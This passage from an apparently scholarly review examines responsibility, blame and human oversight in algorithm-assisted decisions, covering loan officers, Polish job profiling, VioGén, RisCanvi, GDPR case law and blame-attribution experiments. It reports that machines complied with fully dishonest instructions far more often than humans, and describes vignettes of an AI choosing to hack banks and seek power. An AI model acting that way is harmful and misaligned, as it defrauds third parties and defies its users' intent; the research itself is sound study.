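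The next result is harder to explain by a simple wish for control. When participants chose a method for another round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to rely wholly on the model, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. Having some control seems to have made people more willing to give it up, perhaps because it had raised their confidence in the model relative to their confidence in themselves.

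Dietvorst and colleagues measured choices, satisfaction and confidence, but not whether participants felt the forecasts were their own. Pierce and colleagues proposed control as one route to psychological ownership, so slight control over a forecast may well produce some of that feeling. If it does, a bank could get its officers to accept a scoring system by letting them move each score by a point or two. The officers might then feel that the decisions were theirs even though they had contributed almost nothing to them.

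### Choosing an adviser who can take the blame

Following advice can offer more protection when a decision might hurt someone than when the task is harmless, such as forecasting airline passengers, because the person can say she did as she was told. In *Do patients trust computers?* (Promberger and Baron, 2006), people imagined deciding whether to have an operation and said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they went against it.

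Participants were also more likely to follow a recommendation from a physician than one from a computer program, and following the physician relieved them of more responsibility. This suggests a motive for algorithm aversion that has little to do with accuracy. A patient who expects to regret a bad outcome may prefer an adviser who seems better able to share the responsibility. However, participants in 2006 also had good reason to think a physician's advice was better, and they were only imagining how they would feel about the choice.

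In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023), Lior Gazit, Ofer Arazy and Uri Hertz tried to separate responsibility from competence. Their 806 participants considered medical or financial decisions, rated how responsible each adviser would be, and chose between a human and an algorithm. They rated the human advisers as more responsible. The more responsible an adviser seemed, the more likely people were to prefer the human, even after accounting for the advisers' competence.

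Gazit and colleagues also made it harder for some participants to pass responsibility to an adviser. This changed how responsible the human advisers seemed, but not how responsible the algorithms seemed. Participants apparently did not think the algorithm could take much responsibility from them in the first place. This suggests that people who want to share blame will avoid algorithms, contrary to the common worry that workers will use them to escape blame.

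The evidence that responsibility affects people's choice of adviser is still partly correlational. People who already prefer human advisers may call them responsible to justify that preference, or may use "responsible" to mean something like "conscientious". A more convincing experiment would change only the adviser's liability, for instance by telling half the participants that the company behind an algorithm compensates anyone it advises badly. If people care about sharing blame, the participants told this should choose the algorithm more often than the others.

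Language models make it harder to say who would bear the blame. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) argue in *Irresponsible Counselors* that users experience these models as counsellors, although no one is straightforwardly answerable for the advice. Their essay is conceptual and doesn't test whether users notice or mind this.

Professionals also have reason to care which adviser they use because others may judge them for it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. A doctor who expects this might consult a colleague even when she thinks the computer is more accurate. Protecting her reputation is a different motive from wanting to feel less responsible, but both lead to the same behaviour.

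A decision-maker might also be wrong about which adviser will protect her from blame. In the experiment on selfish advice described earlier, the type of adviser did not affect punishment, so choosing the human adviser for protection would have gained her nothing. She might still have chosen the human, because people act on the protection they expect.

If people took advice mainly to protect themselves from blame, they might also use it more when they had more to lose. Introzzi (2025), in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the money at stake in an advice experiment. Higher stakes tended to make people slower without noticeably improving their final judgements, and a more competent adviser improved their use of advice more than higher stakes did. This is only indirect evidence about blame, because losing a bonus is private and people don't have to explain it to anyone harmed by their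 decision.

### Handing over the choice

Someone who delegates a decision to a machine gives up more control than someone who takes its advice, since the machine then makes or carries out the choice. Delegating should therefore make it easier to shed responsibility. Economists have studied delegation with games in which one person can gain money at another's expense.

In *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel used a dictator game, in which one participant decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. They had each decision-maker settle the division jointly with a partner, either another person or a computer. If people find it easier to blame one kind of partner than the other, they should have felt differently in the two arrangements. Kirchkamp and Strobel found that the type of partner had no effect on perceived responsibility or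 guilt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on how people divided the money.

This null result is evidence against the idea that people are especially tempted to act selfishly when their partner is a machine, although a null result can also occur because the experiment was too small or the game too artificial. It also doesn't show whether having any partner makes people feel less responsible, since both kinds of partner could have the same effect.

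Delegation can still protect people from punishment by others. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl report a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The type of adviser did not affect punishment in the advice experiment, but there the person being punished had made the selfish choice herself. When someone delegates, observers have to decide how much of the outcome, if any, to attribute to her.

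Feier and colleagues conclude that machines could give people a stronger incentive to delegate sensitive decisions. But managers would act on that incentive only if they knew or guessed that delegating to a machine attracts less punishment, and cared more about that than about the quality of the decision.

The largest of these projects is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), in which Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 experiments on lying. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more the higher the number reported, so they could gain by lying, with little risk. Some reported the result themselves, while others instructed a machine, in one of several ways, to report it for them.

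| How participants reported the die rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Personally | About 95% |
| By giving the machine explicit rules about what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing examples from which the machine would learn | About half |
| By setting a goal for the machine, between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became less explicit. A participant who turns a dial towards profit can get the same result as one who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6", but without having to state the lie or even picture it clearly. The dial may also exaggerate the difference in honesty, because only its accuracy end meant complete honesty, and people who feel unsure often avoid the end of a scale.

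The vaguer methods of instruction increased cheating both in experiments where participants had to delegate and in those where they could choose. If the effect had come only from dishonest people using a machine to avoid responsibility, it should have disappeared when everyone had to use one. The method of instruction can therefore make people less honest even when they weren't trying to avoid responsibility.

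They may still have had a motive. A participant who has to use the machine may notice that the dial lets her profit without telling an explicit lie, and take the opportunity. Another may set the dial casually, never connect it with lying, and feel little responsibility because she can't see what she has caused. The first has used the machine to shed responsibility and the second has lost some of her sense of it as a side effect, but the honesty rates are the same for both.

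Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or a human agent. Participants did not always request more cheating from the machine than from the person. The agents' behavior differed more than the requests did, with machines far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A human assistant might refuse a manager's dishonest request and so make her face what she has asked for, which she may never have to do if a machine complies.

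### Telling a motive from a side effect

Many results that look like blame-shifting could occur without anyone wanting to shift blame. In the writing and drone experiments, for example, the researchers decided when people would work with AI. The participants who reported less responsibility had therefore not chosen to work with AI in order to feel less responsible, and working with it could have had the same effect on someone who wanted to keep full responsibility.

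To learn whether people use algorithmic advice to avoid responsibility, researchers have to let them choose whether to consult it and vary only how much that choice protects them from blame. For example, a bank could let its loan officers decide for each file whether to look at the system's recommendation. For half the files, the auditor would later see that the officer had consulted it, and for the other half this would stay private. The recommendations would be equally accurate in both halves. If officers consulted the system more often when the auditor would know, at least some of them would be trying to protect themselves from blame. If they consulted it equally often but still felt less responsible for the loans they refused after consulting it, the loss of responsibility would more probably be a side effect.

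The difference affects what the bank should do. An officer who uses the recommendation as cover may stop if her managers refuse to accept "the system advised it" as a reason. That refusal would do little to help an officer who sincerely tried to decide for herself but no longer felt that the decision was hers.

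## When does advice count as the decision?

A manager who refuses to accept "the system advised it" as a reason assumes that the loan officer could have decided otherwise. The bank's rules may allow her to, but a deadline, a long form or the fear of a reprimand can make disagreeing with the system so difficult or risky that she almost never does. The system is then effectively making the decisions, even if its official role is to advise. Whether a system advises or decides therefore depends on what happens in the office that uses it as well as on how the system works.

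### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers have long classified automated systems by how much they leave to the person. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a ten-level scale. The table paraphrases the version that later researchers generally use.

| Level | What the computer does |
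|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks |
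| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without involving the person at all |

Level 6 is the first level at which the system acts even if the person does nothing, so the boundary between advising and deciding seems to lie between levels 5 and 6.

A single scale cannot describe a system that does most of one job and none of another, such as a radar display that collects a lot of information but recommends nothing. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The researchers proposed judging a design mainly by its effects on users, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill,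 and secondarily by its reliability and the harm a wrong decision could do.

Here are four systems the bank might buy, with approximate ratings. The levels in the "choosing" column come from the ten-point scale.

| Loan system | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts documents and flags missing ones | High | Low | Level 1 | None |
| Calculates the chance of default | High | High | Level 1 | None |
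| Recommends refusal, and sends the letter if the officer confirms | High | High | Level 5 | After approval |
| Sends the refusal unless the officer objects by the end of the day | High | High | Level 6 | Automatic |

The system that calculates an applicant's chance of default doesn't recommend a decision, so it stays at level 1 for choosing. But if the bank refuses everyone whose chance of default is above 20%, the officer has nothing left to choose. A level 1 system can therefore determine more decisions than a level 5 system whose users often disagree with it.

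The systems at levels 5 and 6 give the officer the same information and the same two choices, so Douer and Meyer's model gives her the same share under both if she has enough time. In a busy bank, the systems differ in what happens to the files she never reaches.

The levels describe what a design permits, but people may use it differently. Jamieson and Skraaning, two researchers on complex industrial systems, agree with an earlier critic that such models may not describe how operators behave, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. Sheridan himself later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions.

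### How advice turns into a decision

Suppose the system flags 90 applications for refusal in a day, and the officer needs 15 minutes to read a file properly, so she can read 30 in seven and a half hours. If refusals go out unless she objects, the other 60 applicants are refused without anyone considering their applications. If refusals need her confirmation, those 60 files wait, and her manager can see that the bank has too few officers. But she might clear the backlog by confirming the files unread, and the bank's records would then wrongly show that a person had decided those 60 cases.

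Paperwork has a similar effect. If overriding a recommendation requires a written justification that takes ten minutes, and confirming it takes a click, an officer who doubts twelve recommendations a day would need two hours to act on all her doubts. She will probably act on the two or three strongest. Written reasons make her think and give an auditor something to check, but requiring them only when she disagrees discourages her from overriding.

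Fear of blame can change a loan officer's decision without changing her opinion of the applicant. Suppose the bank earns 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when he defaults, so lending is profitable on average whenever the chance of default is below 20%. If the officer approves a loan against the system's advice and the borrower defaults, she expects a reprimand, which she weighs as a loss of 10. She weighs refusing someone who would have repaid as a loss of only 1, because nobody will find out. She will therefore overrule a refusal only if she puts the chance of default below 1 in 11, or about 9%. When the system advises refusal, she refuses every applicant whose chance of default she puts between 9% and 20%, although she believes the bank should lend to them.

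### Three systems that staff seldom overruled

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software used the answers to 24 questions, taking eight from existing records and sixteen from a caseworker, who entered them during an interview. A secret formula produced a recommended profile. The caseworker made the final choice and had to justify it only if it differed from the recommendation. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff changed fewer than 4% of the profiles.

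The stakes were high for the people profiled. According to an article published by the German research institute HIIG, 2% were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III, and the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. People in profile III had no right to take part in the regular programmes, and the optional and outsourced services open to them hardly existed in practice.

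Trust in the algorithm probably doesn't explain the low rate. In the government's own evaluation, described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Staff who found profiling useless had little reason to defer to a profile on its merits, even though a useless profile isn't necessarily wrong. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same system, criticises earlier research for focusing on the limits of human thinking. It identifies policy, organisation, professional norms and technology as further influences on whether frontline staff can oversee an algorithm.

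Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk of further violence to women who have reported gender violence to the police. The score determines the protection each woman gets, from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the score by hand if they think the danger is greater. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

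Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure, possibly from the same study, and concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". Eticas, an auditing organisation, reconstructed the system from outside after the Spanish ministry took no action on its offer of a free and confidential internal audit. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed knew their risk score. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report, adds that the government has not released comprehensive data on how well the system works. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the officers who raised a score were right.

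In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend, harm himself or break the terms of a temporary release. About 750 people work with it every day, and about 100 of them are "validators", who decide whether the estimated risk fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the algorithm and the validators agree "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is an official's estimate from an interview, which is weaker evidence than a published count. It also measures agreement about risk rather than about release, and Camps said that a low-risk inmate may still stay in prison and a high-risk one may still leave.

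### What an override rate leaves out

In a socio-legal article on VioGén and RisCanvi, Martínez Cristóbal argues that the two tools have led professionals to disregard their own judgement through automation bias. This may be true, but a low override rate alone does not prove it. The table shows three invented offices that each handle 1,000 files and override 30 recommendations. Each decision has only two options, so overriding a correct recommendation produces an error.

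| Office | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Overrides that correct an error | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful staff, good system | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Passive staff, poor system | 300 | 30 | 30 | 270 |
| Staff who override at random, good system | 30 | 30 | 1 | 58 |

The careful staff, the passive staff and the staff who override at random all have an override rate of 3%. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know how often each group overrides wrong recommendations and how often it overrides right ones. The careful staff override all of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, while the passive staff override 10% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Those who override at random reject about 3% of both, so their overrides are unrelated to the system's errors. An auditor can seldom calculate these rates in full, because a bank does not learn whether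 the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Staff may also have influenced the result before any recommendation appeared. Polish caseworkers entered most of the answers themselves, and some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. Such a case would appear as agreement in a record of overrides, although the caseworker had decided it. RisCanvi also relies on professionals to interview inmates and judge them on up to 43 items. A validator who accepts the result may be agreeing with her colleagues' assessment as much as with the formula.

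The number of recorded overrides also depends on the rules for making them. Officers can only raise a VioGén score manually, so an officer who thought a woman's score was too high would leave no override in the records. The 95% figure may therefore include cases where the officer disagreed with the score. In Poland, the rules discouraged changes in any direction.

A low override rate limits how much staff can have improved on the system. According to AlgorithmWatch, an official 2014 report gave RisCanvi a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%, which means that it rated as medium or high risk 77% of the inmates who went on to reoffend, and as low risk 57% of those who did not. (The article mistakenly describes the 77% as the share of flagged inmates who reoffended. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of flagged inmates did not reoffend.) Together, these three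 figures imply that about 11% of all inmates reoffended and that the tool classified about 59% of inmates correctly. If validators had changed 5% of the classifications and every change had been right, the share classified correctly would have risen only to about 64%.

This calculation is rough because a "medium risk" rating can be reasonable even if the person never reoffends. The developers have also changed the tool since 2014. One of them, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, told Euronews (2024) that it has distinguished between types of reoffence since 2016, and he believes this has reduced false classifications. A later audit, Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), examined the algorithm's estimates of five risks, but even a good result would not show whether staff correct the mistakes that remain.

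### What the law counts as a decision

Lawyers need a clearer distinction between advice and decision than a ten-point scale provides. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Only individuals have this right, so a sole trader who applied for a loan could rely on it, but a company could not.

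A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. In 2018, European data protection authorities adopted guidelines that reject this and require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention by much the same test. An officer who has the authority to override a decision but no time to read the file meets only part of that test.

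In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a different way around the rule, in which one company produces the score and another makes the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

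The Court found that all three conditions of Article 22 applied to the score. The term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA produced the score by automated means, and the score significantly affected the woman because the German court had found that lenders refuse a consumer with a poor score "in almost all cases". When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies.

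The judges also had a practical concern that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could be left without the explanation she was entitled to. The rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally do not have the information.

Under the judgment, a score's role depends on how others use it. This fits the loan system that calculates a chance of default, which the ten-level scale puts at level 1 for choosing. But the Court set no percentage at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and "almost all cases" referred to consumers with poor scores. A bank might refuse 98% of those consumers while examining everyone else carefully. Its override rate across all applicants would look acceptable, even though the score had determined the outcome for the people it harmed.

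The Court's reasoning applies less clearly to a bank that builds its own scoring model. The Court's broad definition of a decision would cover the score, but its worry about missing explanations would carry less weight, because the bank has both the model and the file. The judgment doesn't require lenders to stop using scores. The case went back to a German court that had serious doubts about whether Germany's statute on scoring provided a valid exception.

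Police and prisons largely fall outside the GDPR, because a separate EU directive with its own restriction on automated decisions covers most of their work. Before the SCHUFA judgment, the law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 "has a big hole" for tools such as RisCanvi, whose output the administration considers but does not have to follow. An inmate would find it very hard to appeal against the algorithm's result, because judges treat the decision as the prison administration's.

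Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is probably only a partial remedy, because explaining the bias to people in Skitka's flight simulator reduced one kind of error but not the other. An employer could also meet the duty to make overriding possible and still have staff who never override the system.

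These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists by purpose, including assessing people's creditworthiness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 that would let firms use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

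The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition on solely automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards, and kept stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. British organisations may therefore have less need to add a token human, since they can more often lawfully automate the whole decision.

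### The dispute over human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 of them and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. He thinks the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. Requiring oversight then makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. Agencies and vendors can also "shirk accountability", because when something goes wrong there is always an employee who could have stopped it.

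The Polish system illustrates his argument. The law required help suited to each person's needs, but the ministry adjusted the formula to put about 60% of unemployed people into the middle profile and 20% into each of the other two. It later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that the software let the government abandon access rules based on legally defined groups "under a pretence of technical improvement". A caseworker could move one person to another profile, but she had no power over the targets and no way of knowing about them.

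Caseworkers had the final say for four years, but the corrections came from elsewhere. A watchdog organisation won access to the formula in court. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data it could use. The government withdrew the system after the court ruled against it.

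A defender of oversight can reply that Green sets the wrong standard, because staff who miss most errors are still worth having if they catch more than they introduce and the cost is acceptable. The defender can also point out that laboratory participants know little about the cases in front of them, while a professional may have information that the algorithm lacks.

The best field evidence for this reply comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) used a software fault that had made the system display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They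 also had the caller's account, so a wrong score could clash with what they had heard. The study did not establish that children were safer as a result, but it did compare how staff treated right and wrong scores, which an override rate alone does not show.

In some workplaces, people who override algorithmic advice tend to get worse results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn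 and Danielle Li studied firms that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often went against the test's recommendations hired employees who left sooner.

Evidence that algorithms help people does not settle the dispute either. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Crowdsourced participants, students, practitioners and professionals who use the real tool predicted whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years for a new crime. An earlier version of the study (2022) reports that algorithmic support systematically made their predictions more accurate. This supports giving people the algorithm, but a case for oversight needs a comparison between the algorithm alone and the algorithm with a person who can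 overrule it. One of the researchers, Andrés Pueyo, helped create RisCanvi.

On this evidence, overriding the system helps when the person has relevant information that the system lacks, and often hurts when she is only reweighing the same facts. If one loan officer has phoned the applicant and learned of a new contract, and another just dislikes the score, a rule that gives both the final say will produce good overrides and bad ones.

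Another argument for human intervention doesn't depend on accuracy. Someone who has lost a benefit or a loan may have a legitimate claim to put her case to a person who can change the result, even if that person rarely does. Green's evidence doesn't refute this, but it suggests that the conversation can achieve less if the official has no time or must answer to a manager for every exception.

Green's proposal still allows human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could adopt the system. The Center for Democracy & Technology's policy brief *Humans in the Loop* (2025) is more favourable to oversight, but treats it as one of several necessary practices and concedes that there is little research on what it should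 look like.

The remaining disagreement is largely about who must produce the evidence, and when. Green's proposal would bar an agency from using the system without evidence. Article 14 requires a developer to make effective oversight possible, but nobody has to show in advance that the staff of a particular office will correct more errors than they cause. The field studies favour Green, because the hotline workers and most of the judges had the power to override, and only a test of how they used it could have distinguished the two groups.

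## Whom do other people hold responsible for an AI-assisted decision?

An applicant wrongly refused by a bank can't test how its staff use their power to override the AI. She knows that one decision went badly and has, at best, a short account of how the bank reached it. Jurors and newspaper readers are in much the same position. Psychologists recreate this position by giving people short descriptions of a decision, varying some details at random, and asking how responsible each party was.

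### A driver and a warning

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked whether people hold an AI system responsible when it only draws attention to a danger. If people see the system as a second agent, they should shift some responsibility to it from its user. If they see it as a tool, the user should keep all of her responsibility, and perhaps get more because she was better informed.

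In the main experiment, 746 people read about a driver at a junction in bad visibility, where an approaching car had priority. The story varied in whether the driver's AI assistant was active, whether it communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and whether the cars crashed. Each participant read one version and rated statements about the driver and the assistant from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). Another 194 people read a crash story in which the device was not described as AI. The table shows how responsibility ratings changed when the system was active instead of inactive.

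| Story | Change for the driver | Change for the system |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, no crash | −43 | +137 |
| Device without AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

Voice and vibration produced much the same ratings. Participants held the active assistant about as responsible as the driver when the cars did not crash, but rated it 68 points below the driver when they did. Longin and colleagues suggest that people may treat AI advice as they treat human advice, holding advisers more responsible for good results than for bad ones. But they describe the outcomes by whether the warning prevented the accident, so readers of the crash story could reasonably have thought the assistant had worked properly.

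Participants divided responsibility in this way while consistently calling the assistant a tool, which the researchers regard as a contradiction. For the crash, the contradiction is smaller than it sounds. The inactive assistant scored 143 points below the driver, whose rating could not exceed 100, so its own average was at most −43. The active assistant scored 47 points higher, so its average was at most 4, close to neutral. On average, participants no longer firmly rejected the idea that the assistant was responsible, but they did not really accept it either. By the same arithmetic, the active assistant's rating was at least 37 when the cars did not crash, so people clearly did give it credit.

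Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility shifts away from the driver only when the system uses AI. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the system's own rating. The driver's rating also fell by 17 points with the ordinary device, and although the researchers' main test found no significant effect, the 95% confidence interval for that drop (6 to 29 points) excludes zero. The difference between this drop and the 28-point drop with AI could easily be chance, while the difference between the two systems' ratings (+47 and −14) is unlikely to be. No participants read about an ordinary device that helped to prevent a crash, so we can't tell whether the large credit for the assistant depended on AI.

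### A reviewer with less and less to do

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave the AI a larger role in the decision. Their 300 participants, aged 18 to 35 and without legal expertise, each read one of three versions of a scenario in which a completed sentencing recommendation had given too little weight to mitigating information. They then rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI each were on a scale from 1 to 7.

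| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended an outcome, with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

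Participants held the reviewer less responsible in each successive version, and in the last one they held the AI more responsible than the person. But as Liu and Li point out, the AI's work and the reviewer's power changed together. Participants may have excused the reviewer because the AI was doing more sophisticated work, or because she had less power to change the result. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need another version in which the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer kept full power to examine and reject it. Without one, we can't predict from this experiment how applicants would judge a loan officer whose bank buys a better model but leaves her time and authority unchanged.

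Participants also rated how much the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own and how much control she had. Ownership ratings fell from 5.66 to 4.70 to 3.88, and control ratings from 5.07 to 3.94 to 3.32. But participants had read whether the reviewer could reject the recommendation before they were asked whether she could override it. Anyone who paid attention would give a lower control rating in the last version, even if control had no effect on how they assigned blame. Liu and Li tried statistical models that placed ownership before control and others that reversed the order. Both fitted the data, and Liu and Li don't claim that either identifies a cause. The results therefore don't establish that observers blame people less for decisions that seem less their own. The ownership ratings are also observers' opinions, so they don't measure how a reviewer would feel.

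The responsibility score has a similar limitation because it averages answers about legal responsibility, accountability, blame, the duty to prevent errors and responsibility for confirming the recommendation. A reader might blame the reviewer in the last version much less but think her duty to prevent errors was just as strong, and the average would not show this.

### The same act by a person and by a machine

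*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) compared an AI system with a person in the same role, which neither of the previous experiments did. It used a story about a bank robbery by computer. In some versions, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts. In others, the user asks only for money, and the system decides to hack the banks. Other versions swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person carried it out. British and American participants rated blame from 0 to 100.

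| Story | Blame for the one who gave the instruction | Blame for the one who hacked the banks |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 (person) | 47 (AI) |
| AI orders the hacking, person does it | 57 (AI) | 87 (person) |
| Person asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 (person) | 74 (AI) |
| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | 26 (AI) | 94 (person) |

In every role, the person received 20 to 40 points more blame than an AI that did the same thing. Judgements of who caused the loss followed a similar pattern. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free than a person to depart from its instructions. Yet in another version, the AI pursued power on its own initiative and hacked the banks to get it. Blame in that version (73 for the AI and 49 for the user) was almost the same as when the user had asked for money.

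The story in which a person carries out an AI's order is the closest to acting on advice, and the person in that story took most of the blame. But an order to commit a crime is very different from a recommendation to refuse a loan, which an honest loan officer might follow in good faith.

Blame also depended on how the researchers described the AI. When they presented it as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, participants gave the user who had only asked for money 28 points of blame instead of 50, even though the user's conduct was the same. The researchers recruited a separate group for each version, with average ages of about 45 and 38, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

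*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when two team members were jointly responsible, people assigned more responsibility to the human than to the AI. This is compatible with the findings of Longin and colleagues, who compared an active assistant with an inactive one, because people can shift some responsibility to an AI system and still shift less than they would to a human in its place. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, participants assigned some responsibility to advisers, but less to an AI than to a human, for both selfish and generous decisions. They used a scale where 50 meant that adviser and decision-maker shared responsibility equally and lower numbers meant that the decision-maker held more of it. For generous decisions, the average ratings were 37.50 with a human adviser and 34.95 with an AI.

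The word "responsible" may also cover several judgements that can differ from each other. In two experiments with 200 people each, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked participants to judge people and AI systems involved in bail decisions. Participants blamed humans and AI systems about equally for the same task, but they gave humans more responsibility for the present and future, such as a duty. Similarly, an applicant could blame the scoring system for her refusal and still think it was the officer's job to prevent the next mistake.

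### Doctors before mock jurors

Some legal scholars expected American malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts judge care largely by what doctors normally do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 remained after exclusions, mostly for failing comprehension checks. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system recommends either a standard chemotherapy dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg) for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

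Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, and have no malpractice juries. In the table, higher numbers mean a more reasonable decision and so a lower risk of liability. (The article gives one of the doctors' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

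| Dose given | AI's advice | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | Germans, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
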